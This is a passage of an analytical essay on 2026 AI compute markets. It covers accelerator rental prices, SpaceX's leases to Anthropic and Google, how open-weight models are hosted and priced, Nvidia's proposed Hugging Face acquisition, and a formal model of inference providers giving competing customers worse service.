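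The direction of these prices is more certain than their level. Buyers and sellers negotiate most contracts in private, and Compute Desk complained in May, in *What does a B300 cost?*, that neither side knew what others had paid. SemiAnalysis bases its H100 figure on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. It also arranges some rentals itself, which gives it inside knowledge but a stake in the market. Silicon Data, another data company, found a much smaller rise for the B200. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports Silicon Data's figures for May to November as 28% for immediate rental, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. Prices for longer commitments rose less, which suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease.

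The shortage began to ease in November. Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10%, which SemiAnalysis described as the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply".

SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. Nvidia was working with several smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts into use, mostly on contracts of one to three years. By the ratio above, that is enough for almost 290,000 chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was building 3 gigawatts and planned to rent some of it out short-term. New American rules on remote access to chips had also left about 300 megawatts without its foreign tenants. Buyers could again reserve 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027 and bargain over the price.

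### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX began renting out computing capacity on a large scale partly by accident. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, to the company's other sites. SpaceX leased the site to its competitor Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029.

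These agreements are less firm than the five-year contracts described above. Either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion of the $45 billion headline figure is firmly committed at any time. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the same notice period applies to Google's agreement after the end of 2026. The short notice lets Anthropic leave if it finds cheaper compute, but SpaceX can also take back machines that Anthropic needs to serve its customers.

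Google's agreement covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips at roughly $11.50 per chip per hour. Smaller customers of SpaceX used to pay $15 to $15.50 an hour for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300. In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut this to between $10 and $12, a fall of 20% to 35% (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The cut removed the premium that small customers had been paying because they could not get the chips elsewhere.

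SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX then offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate at the time of $6.53. This is weak evidence that demand for AI was falling, since Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing quickly and the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell. But the discount indicates that SpaceX expected older chips to lose value.

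Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the market had split in two. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising, sometimes sharply, for large clusters with fast links, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up. Musk has an interest in convincing investors that his data centres are still in demand. But he also publicly offered to rent GB300 chips from others to run Grok, provided that they were already switched on, so that SpaceX could use Colossus 2 entirely for training. This offer suggests that such chips are scarce.

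If Musk is right, the shortage has eased most for the customers who worry about access to inference. The contract-summary company can start with one server and add more one at a time, whereas training a leading model requires a large linked cluster. A developer that wants to serve a very large model to millions of people has a harder time because it competes for the newest systems with companies that also want them for training.

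### Shortage, costly finance or market power

High prices alone do not prove that anyone has market power. Prices also rise when demand grows faster than suppliers can build factories, which takes years, or when firms that would supply more compute cannot borrow cheaply. Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause of high prices | Production | Unsold chips | Profit margins |
|---|---|---|---|
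| Temporary shortage | At full capacity and expanding | Few | High, then falling as new capacity opens |
| Costly finance | Able to make more than buyers can pay for | Many, because cloud companies cannot borrow | Ordinary for suppliers throughout |
| Market power | Held back, or slow to expand | Few | High even after there has been time to expand |

The direct cost of borrowing explains little of the rent for cloud accelerators. If an accelerator and its share of the server cost $50,000 and the owner repays the money over five years, the owner needs $1.43 for every hour of those five years at 8% interest, or $1.74 at 16%. Repaying within two years at 16% would raise the figure to only $3.56. Electricity, buildings and staff add to these costs, but a rent above $9 an hour still leaves a large margin.

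Finance has more influence over who can build. The companies with the best credit reserved most of the new chips in 2026. *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on accelerators in 2028 from $1.04 trillion to $758 billion, partly because lending had tightened. The other reasons were weaker growth in demand and the results of the American midterm elections, which SemiAnalysis considered bad for data-centre construction. Costly finance could therefore cause a shortage later, because data centres left unfunded in 2027 would not open.

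The rental market behaved much as one would expect in a temporary shortage. Rents rose when spare capacity ran out and fell when new supply was expected, and SpaceX cut its prices instead of leaving chips idle. Construction delays do not seem to have been the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

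While the shortage lasted, sellers had considerable bargaining power. Before late 2025, neoclouds competed on price to keep their machines busy. SemiAnalysis found that a few months later they could choose their customers, set the dates and ask for larger prepayments. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the cost of components, which led some cloud operators to delay or abandon new clusters and made the shortage worse. Such power can disappear within months, as SpaceX's small customers discovered.

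Nvidia's position also looks less secure than one would expect from its market share. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic already buys accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, and Nvidia's chips give it no advantage in performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis now expects Nvidia to charge about $98,000 for a future chip called Feynman, down from the $110,000 it previously assumed. Customers who depend on Nvidia's software would also benefit from the lower price, unless Nvidia can charge them more than it charges Anthropic.

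The case for lasting market power is stronger in memory. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of almost 80%. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity this year, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of that quarter's operating profit. Samsung is expected to raise its HBM4 prices in 2027 even as analysts think it will gain market share, which suggests that buyers have few alternatives. The industry also has a record of collusion. In the 2000s, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of ordinary memory chips. The OECD warns that the risk of collusion may grow as parts of the AI supply chain mature.

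There may be an innocent explanation here too. New memory factories take years to build, and manufacturers that expanded in past booms often suffered in the gluts that followed, so even firms that compete hard would probably be cautious about building. High margins during a shortage fit either explanation. It should become clearer which is right once the factories now under construction open. If margins then fall back towards the levels of earlier years, the profits of 2026 were the result of a shortage. If they stay near 80% while the three manufacturers could produce more, competition authorities will have reason to ask why none of them is cutting prices to win customers.

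## What open weights change when others own the hardware

Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, but eight B200 accelerators to run it would have cost about $670,000 a year at the rents of late November 2026. Sums like this support a common argument that open-weight models do little to spread control over AI:

1. Useful models need large machines.
2. Few firms own such machines.
3. Whoever owns a machine decides who may run a model on it, and on what terms.
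4. Publishing a model's weights therefore spreads the right to run it, but not the ability.

It is easy to leave out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The hardware needed to run a useful model depends on the user. A lawyer can run a compressed model on a workstation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that countries and organisations without accelerators can download smaller models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs. But a company that wants to offer the newest models to thousands of customers at once still needs large machines.

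Ownership of accelerators is concentrated, but the largest owners rent out much of what they have, as do the neoclouds, so a company can run a large model without owning any.

The argument's weakest premise is the one about owners' decisions. A company turned away by a closed provider loses access to the model, but one turned away by a compute owner can run an open-weight model on another owner's machines. This helps little when nobody else has spare machines, as was often the case in spring 2026. The argument is therefore stronger in a shortage, but even then compute owners hold control more as a group than individually.

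### Which powers move with the weights

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, limit how fast they send requests, update its safeguards, cut off a customer and withdraw the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses all these powers over any copy someone else downloads. The paper treats this as a reason to keep the weights of the most capable models private.

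Many customers use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which runs the model and sells access to it. The host then has most of the power over those customers that the developer of a closed model would have. Only people who run the model on their own machines avoid this.

| Power | What publishing the weights changes | What stays with the compute owner |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Anyone can copy it, and the developer cannot take copies back | Nothing |
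| Modify it | Anyone can, within the licence | The machines for retraining a large model |
| Run it at small scale | Anyone with a suitable computer can, if the model is small or heavily compressed | Almost nothing |
| Run it at large scale | Any company may, within the licence | The ability, because it takes many accelerators |
| Set the price | Hosts can undercut the developer | The rent that hosts pay, which limits how far they can cut prices |
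| Refuse service | The developer can no longer keep a customer from the model | Each owner can refuse the use of its own machines |
| Switch it off | Nobody can switch off every copy | Each owner can stop the copies on its own machines |

Open weights give the public almost complete control over copying, modifying and small-scale use of a model, but whoever has the accelerators still controls running it for many customers. How much the power over price, refusal and shutdown shifts depends on how many independent hosts a customer can choose from.

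### The market for hosting open models

Popular open models have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes customers' requests, in the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek V3.1. Requests were less evenly spread than hosts, with the five most popular model families receiving 87% of those the study compared.

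For most models the choice is narrower. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured six open models and found between 4 and 11 hosts for each. They put the same questions to every host and compared price, speed and accuracy. On problems that took several steps of arithmetic, the results were:

| Model | Hosts tested | Dearest price as a multiple of the cheapest | Correct answers, worst to best host |
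|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.1 | 40% to 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 2.3 | 100% at every host |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8.8 | 56% to 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 1.9 | 53% to 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 2.0 | 80% to 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4 | 1.5 | 100% at every host |

These tests were small, so the percentages are rough. In larger tests of 150 questions each, one host's version of Llama 3.3 70B scored close to other hosts' versions on general knowledge but far worse on multi-step reasoning. Hosts start from the same weights, but they compress them by different amounts and run them with different software. Customers cannot see these differences from the price list. More expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate.

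A host can change what its customers receive without changing the model's name. But a customer who tested the hosts and chose the cheapest one that was reliable and nearly as accurate as the best typically paid half of what the most expensive host charged.

He and colleagues repeated their measurements over 43 days. List prices hardly moved, but the best choice of host changed in several cases, mainly because hosts recovered from outages, began to limit requests or left the market. If the developer of a closed model and its cloud partners had outages, limited requests or stopped selling the model, customers would have nowhere else to buy it.

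Developers keep some influence over the price after they publish the weights. Li and colleagues found that hosts' list prices for many models cluster near the price the developer charges for its own service. The figures in the table fit this loosely. Prices varied little for models from Mistral and DeepSeek, which sell access themselves. They varied most for Meta's older Llama models, though prices for Llama 4 Maverick varied only twofold.

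Open models are much cheaper than closed ones. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson says hosts generally charge less than 10% of the leading closed models' price per token. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding of a smaller gap, with open models costing six times less to deploy.

Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which restrain the prices of patented ones. He argues that if the closed developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open models, at least for easier tasks, and that this threat restrains prices even if nobody leaves. The comparison is weaker where compute is scarce. A factory can make more generic pills fairly quickly, but a host that suddenly gained millions of users would need more accelerators, and the closed developers would still hold long leases on many of the existing ones.

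Estimates of how much open models are used vary widely by source. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, found that open models processed the most tokens in the summer of 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to a cheap or available host, but that most of the revenue still went to closed models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites research that put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, which would mean that they earned nearly five times as much as open models for the same amount of use. That revenue pays for accelerators, and closed developers can outbid most hosts for them.

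OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Activant Capital says OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and people trying things out, while large companies tend to buy through the hyperscalers. The firm estimates that OpenRouter handles 5% to 10% of the world's tokens. That is probably too high, since the firm also reports that a single host, Fireworks, processes nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter. About 95% of Fireworks' volume comes from models that customers have fine-tuned on their own examples, which OpenRouter does not offer. Total use of open models may therefore be much larger than OpenRouter's data suggest.

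### Why many hosts may share a few landlords

Counting hosts can overstate a customer's independence. Li and colleagues counted companies that sell access, but several of them could be renting machines from the same cloud. A customer who moves between two such hosts still depends on that cloud. When B200 rental prices roughly quadrupled during 2026, every host that rented B200s without a long contract faced the same increase, whichever model it ran.

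The hyperscalers also sell open models themselves. Activant Capital notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer them alongside closed models, so a customer can change models without changing clouds. In March 2026 Microsoft added Fireworks' technology to its Azure platform. Fireworks runs the models, but Microsoft keeps the billing, the interface and the access-management tools, and stores customers' fine-tuned weights on its platform. Activant Capital argues that Fireworks gained distribution but gave up its relationship with customers.

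Fine-tuning an open model has benefits, but it can leave the customer with a model almost as hard to move as a closed one. The software company Notion cut its response time from two seconds to 350 milliseconds with a fine-tuned model, and Baseten, a hosting company, says customers leave closed providers partly because they cannot own the weights. However, a host may tune a customer's weights to its own software, which makes them run less well elsewhere, and it may not let the customer take them at all.

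### Licences, delays and withheld weights

Hosts can run only the models that developers publish, and the terms of publication have become less generous. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2.6 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Mistral has put conditions on commercial use of some models. Alderson also notes that Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark models, and that Alibaba has increasingly offered new models first, or only, through its own API.

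The trend is not uniform. DeepSeek made its licence more permissive, and Moonshot AI and Mistral still publish very large models. A rule about displaying a name is a light burden and affects only very successful products. The bigger risk is that the best developers stop publishing their models.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones, while Activant Capital estimates six. If all developers stopped releasing weights today, existing copies would keep working, but after a year they would be 16 to 18 months behind at the same rate of progress. That would matter little to a firm that summarises contracts, but a great deal to one that sells a coding assistant. Activant Capital found that a model's intelligence ranking predicted its use on OpenRouter, but its value for money did not.

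Publishing weights is expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access to models, because doing so creates competitors. It makes more sense for a company that sells something else, such as chips, whose sales grow when good models are free.

### Widder, West and Whittaker's critique of "open" AI

The best-known version of the argument about ownership comes from David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) summarises it as the claim that even the most open models do not allow meaningful participation while a few firms hold the capacity to train and run them. The firms that can train the largest models also rent out the machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* credits the critics with identifying "openwashing", the practice of advertising a system as open when it offers little openness.

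*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) accepts much of this argument but still finds value in open models. It studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members want to work offline, keep sensitive data at home and avoid silent updates that change how a model behaves. Some also want to remove the developer's safety restrictions, which many safety researchers regard as a danger of open release. The paper describes open models as a means to "autonomy under constraint" more than to democracy.

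Forum members are enthusiasts who have chosen this way of working, so their experience is weak evidence of what most companies need. But institutions have similar reasons to run models privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions organisations that must keep data on their own premises, places without reliable internet, and security teams that need to inspect a model and run it on their own systems during an attack.

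Economists have a different reply, that open models can increase competition among cloud providers of inference. Lee and colleagues cite this finding from Nagle and others, and the price differences between hosts support it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* considers a further objection, that the concentration of compute may be temporary, as it was with other expensive technologies that became cheap. The paper cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of reaching middling benchmark scores fell about 40-fold a year, though such falls help least those who must keep up with the best models.

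The critics' case is much stronger for training, which needs one enormous linked cluster, than for inference, which a company can start with a single server. People who download a model also have no say in what the next one will be like. For inference, the critique applies mainly to firms that serve very large models to many people, and to everyone else during a hardware shortage.

### Who makes private use possible

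Lee and colleagues tested the critique where it should be weakest, among people who don't need the cloud. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers and underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on standard processors, and by March 2026 it supported 104 model families. The researchers analysed 7,681 changes to its code and looked up who made them.

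Private users have a wider choice of chipmakers than data centres do. Versions for Nvidia's software made up 24% of the downloads that Lee and colleagues could link to a type of hardware, and Apple, Huawei, AMD and Intel each had between 4% and 9%. But Nvidia has become influential in Vulkan, the part of the program meant to work on any maker's graphics chips. Its engineers made about half of the changes to that part by 2026, and one of them added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have. Another contributor immediately asked whether a version for other makers' chips could follow. The change did not stop rival chips from working, but it shows how a company can shape a shared tool to favour its own products.

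The companies that publish models made only about 7% of the changes that let llama.cpp run particular models. The program's core team and volunteers made most of the rest. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face, whose website most developers use to share open models. Hugging Face staff had already helped build the tools that find a model on the site, convert it to llama.cpp's format and load it. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally moves the computing to people's own machines, while control over which models are easy to find and run becomes concentrated elsewhere.

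### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in the announcement that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Bologa puts Hugging Face's annual revenue at $150 million, so the price is about 86 times revenue.

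Hugging Face had been careful to avoid this kind of dependence. Its investors included Google, Amazon, Intel and AMD as well as Nvidia, and Lee and colleagues argue that its influence rested on being neutral enough for competitors to share. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 and had called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". According to Huang, it was Delangue who approached Nvidia about the sale.

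Nvidia's likeliest motive for buying Hugging Face is that people who download open models still need hardware to run them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are developing their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. Hosts and small companies that run open models are a separate group of customers, and Hugging Face's popular website could help Nvidia keep them. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reported that an analyst was puzzled about how Nvidia would earn money from other people's models. Selling hardware to these customers is an obvious answer.

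Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder, continue to support other companies' clouds and chips, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be the central issue in the merger reviews. The announcement sets no end date for the promise and names nobody who could enforce it.

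Nvidia could also keep the promise and still gain an advantage by offering the simplest instructions for its own chips, making them the default option or supporting new models on them a few weeks earlier. Fortune describes a worry that model developers will design for Nvidia's hardware if that is the easiest way to launch on the site. AMD's chips would still work, but fewer people would use them, and hosts would lose some of the competition between chipmakers that keeps their costs down.

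This power is limited because a developer can publish the same weights on several sites. A rival site would also cost far less to build than a chip factory, though it would have to persuade millions of developers to move. Hugging Face is therefore a much less convincing bottleneck than the accelerators, and the deal matters mainly because one company would have a strong position in both model hosting and accelerators.

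The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to a 28 October Reuters report that cited two people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. An older investigation into how Nvidia sells its chips and invests in other firms is still under way. The department is also reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion licensing deal with the chipmaker Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

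In Europe, ten civil society organisations wrote to competition authorities asking for an investigation. They argued that if Nvidia steers open-source AI towards its own products, Europe could exchange dependence on other companies' models for dependence on Nvidia's chips. Their concern is close to the argument about compute owners, but it is about the power of the company that designs the accelerators.

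It is unclear whether the European Commission can examine the deal. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, and Hugging Face falls well short. In 2024 the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that was also below the threshold, after Italy's competition authority referred the case. The Commission approved it, and the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* criticised the Commission for not investigating more thoroughly.

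Nvidia still challenged the review in court. According to EUR-Lex's summary of its application, Nvidia argues that the Commission had no right to accept a case that fell below both EU and national thresholds, because the Italian authority's power to call in such deals was too loosely defined. Judges are due to rule in December 2026. If they agree with Nvidia, the Commission could lose one way to review the Hugging Face deal before deciding whether to use it.

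## How a compute owner can disadvantage customers it competes with

If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, it could make rival chips a little less convenient to use without shutting any of them out. Similarly, a company that rents out accelerators, or sells access to a model running on them, can give slightly worse service to customers it competes with. Unlike refusing to serve them, this is hard to detect and lets the company keep their payments.

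### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by pushing up its competitors' costs. The competitors then have to charge more or produce less, so the firm benefits straight away, even if they stay in business. This is safer than predatory pricing, the older theory of how a large firm drives out competitors, in which it sells below cost until they close and then raises its prices. The losses from predatory pricing come first, and the profits may never arrive. Raising competitors' costs can also be cheap. One example in the paper is a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing to meet. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

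*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) describes examples from older networks. Standard Oil allegedly charged competitors more to use its pipelines while it cut the price of refined products. AT&T was held liable for denying competing long-distance companies equal access to its local telephone network, but not for predatory pricing. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a case closer to a shortage of compute, in which the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors, without buying any power itself. Long leases on accelerators would resemble Alcoa's contracts if the tenants left the machines idle, but OpenAI and Anthropic use what they rent.

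Harming a competitor does not always harm consumers. Salop and Scheffman showed that a profitable cost-raising strategy can lower the market price, and that total welfare can rise if production moves from a high-cost firm to a lower-cost one.

A compute owner has an extra reason not to disadvantage a competitor that is also its customer, because it could lose that customer's business. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 a month from each user of a contract-summary tool that another company runs on its machines, and $12 a month from each user of its own competing tool. If it slows down the customer's tool, which has 1,000 users, and 100 of them leave, it loses $200 a month. If 40 of those 100 switch to its own tool, it earns $480 from them, for a net gain of $280. But if the customer notices and moves to another cloud, the cloud company loses $2,000 a month. The slowdown is therefore profitable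 only if the chance of losing the customer is below about 12%.

### How to serve a competitor worse

An operator can easily slow a competitor's requests by placing them further back in the queue, in larger batches or on older chips. The average response time may hide the difference, so engineers also measure the slowest responses, for example with the p95, the time within which 95% of responses arrive. If one request in 20 is very slow, an agent that calls the model 50 times in a row for a task will get two or three very slow responses on average.

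Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send each minute. A tight limit does not affect a small company until the company becomes popular, and then the limit prevents it from taking on more users.

Providers can also withhold features from some customers, such as the ability to process very long documents or use outside tools. They can release new models to some customers later than to others. A coding tool can lose some of its users after a delay of even a few weeks.

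Steering takes customers away from a competitor without changing the quality of its service. When someone asks an AI assistant to book a flight or summarise a contract, the assistant may choose which company's tool does the work, and the assistant's owner can make it favour the owner's tools. In a model that Besanson published in April 2026, this favouritism increases when the owner's tools earn it more profit, when users are less attentive, and when the assistant's choices are harder to check afterwards.

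In a shortage, an owner can serve itself first. A customer that cannot get more accelerators stops growing, whatever price it is willing to pay.

### When an inference service becomes "cognitive infrastructure"

These methods work only on customers who cannot easily leave. Besanson and Celani call an inference service "cognitive infrastructure" if it meets three conditions:

1. Products rely on it, and switching to an alternative would require substantial re-engineering and testing, or would make the product measurably worse, more expensive or less compliant with regulations.
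2. The firm or small group of firms that controls access and quality also sells products that compete with its customers' products.
3. The controller can raise competitors' costs or lower their quality without openly charging them more.

A coding tool built around features of Anthropic's Claude models probably depends on a competitor, since Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. A company that runs an open-weight model on a neocloud's accelerators is not in this position if the neocloud has no software of its own, because the neocloud then has no reason to harm it.

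Besanson and Celani's definition is easier to meet than the essential facilities doctrine, since the service need not be strictly indispensable. They would use it to decide which providers should have duties of equal treatment. They present the concept as falsifiable, but do not say how much re-engineering counts as substantial. In a later paper, Besanson scores reliance, integration and switching costs from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for each, though he assigns the reliance and switching-cost scores mostly by judgement.

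Competition officials call one pattern "open early, closed late", in which a provider attracts developers with generous access, then tightens the terms once they have built products that depend on it. In Besanson's model, the provider treats everyone equally at first, then lowers the quality until its customers are only just better off staying than paying to switch.

### A model of the quality gap

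The core of Besanson's paper is a model of one company that sells access to inference and also runs an app that competes with its customers' apps. Better service for a rival app makes its owner more likely to stay and pay for access, but it also draws users away from the provider's own app. The provider gives rivals worse service than itself when the users it gains are worth more than the access fees it risks losing. The formula is

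quality gap = (1 ÷ γ) × { α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] − p × ρ × η ÷ q }

Inside the braces, the part before the minus sign is the provider's gain from winning users, and the part after it is the access revenue at risk.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from inference | 0.6 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own app | 1.43 |
| S | Market share of the provider's app | 0.3 |
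| s | Market share of each rival app | 0.1 |
| p | Price a rival pays for access | 0.031, 0.062 or 0.093 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| η | Entry elasticity, the percentage change in ρ when quality changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| γ | Cost parameter, which sets how expensive quality is to provide | 1 |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive | calculated below |

The provider improves its own service until further improvement costs more than it earns. Its own quality is α × m × S × (1 − S) ÷ γ, or 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.180. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but only comparisons between values mean anything here. The quality that rivals receive has to satisfy

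γ × q = p × ρ × η ÷ q − α × m × S × s

The last term, the users lost to each rival, is 0.026. If access costs 0.062, the solution is q = 0.145, which leaves a gap of 0.035. Holding market shares fixed, the three access prices give:

| Access price | Provider's own quality | Rivals' quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| 0.062 | 0.180 | 0.145 | 0.035 |
| 0.093 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 |

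When the provider charges the highest access price, it earns too much from each rival to gain by treating that rival worse. A cap on access prices could therefore backfire if nobody checked service quality, because the provider would earn less from each rival and might then gain by giving it worse service.

The gap also closes if rivals are more sensitive to quality. At the middle price, raising the entry elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 has the same effect as raising the price to 0.093. The gap widens if inference matters more to the finished product. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.8 would widen it from 0.035 to about 0.10 at the middle price. A higher margin on the provider's own app also widens the gap, and a higher cost of providing quality narrows it. Having more rivals could widen or narrow it.

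### Limits of the model

The model has only one provider, but in the figures Besanson cites, Anthropic had 32% of business use of model APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Customers can switch between them, and software that sends requests to several providers makes this easier. The model's entry elasticity includes both switching and leaving the market. If a tool could change provider in an afternoon, its elasticity would be very high and the gap would disappear.

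Two other simplifications bias the model in opposite directions. Rivals in the model pay a flat fee for access, whereas real customers pay by the token, so a provider that drives users away from a rival also sells fewer tokens to that rival. The model therefore overstates the provider's incentive to give rivals worse service. But it also assumes that rivals know what quality they will get before they enter. This understates the incentive, because real customers may not notice that their service is worse than the provider's own, and so may not leave.

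Most of the numbers are assumptions, and Besanson presents his results as a comparison of risks, not as measurements. But his figures for individual companies do not fit his formula. He gives implied gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but the gap cannot be larger than the provider's own quality, which with the inputs he lists is at most 0.08 for Google and 0.09 for OpenAI. Under his formula, neither company has a reason to discriminate at the access price he assumes, 0.15. The model helps show what strengthens or weakens the incentive to discriminate, but it does not establish which companies are most likely to do so.

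### Keeping the best model for selected customers

A provider can also reserve its most capable model for itself and chosen partners. Besanson describes such restricted tiers with two numbers. The tier gap is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best public one, as a fraction of the restricted model's score. Partner exclusivity is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. The provider's gain from exclusion rises with either number, as long as the other is above zero.

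Besanson's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to about 12 partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, while other customers could use Claude Opus 4.7. For cybersecurity, he puts the tier gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and exclusivity at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which he would have regulators look more closely. This probably overstates the exclusion, since most of Anthropic's paying customers do not sell security products and had no use for the model in that field.

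Besanson argues that ordinary competition does not erode this advantage, which lasts until the provider chooses to release the model. But another developer can release an equally good model. If the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a restricted tier may lose its lead soon, though a few months can be enough to win customers who then find it hard to leave.

### Windsurf and Cursor

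The two clearest documented cases are open refusals involving coding tools. In June 2025 the start-up Windsurf reported that Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion, although Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that the purchase was unconfirmed. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he gave this as the main reason and limited computing resources as another.

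Windsurf also had no direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day, while The American Bazaar noted that the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot apparently did. Windsurf's users could still use the models by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, but they had to arrange and pay for that access separately, which is much closer to raising a rival's costs than to shutting it out.

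In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, which now belongs to SpaceX. The planned date was 12 November, about 11 weeks later (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The two companies' leaders are also personal adversaries, and Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial earlier in the year (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor*).

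In both cases, the supplier withheld access to a closed model rather than to machines, and did so after a competitor bought the customer or reportedly planned to. A tool using an open-weight model could have moved to another host. The cases show that suppliers will openly cut off a competitor, but they are not evidence of the hidden slowdowns in Besanson's model. He found no public measurements of such slowdowns as of April 2026.

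### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

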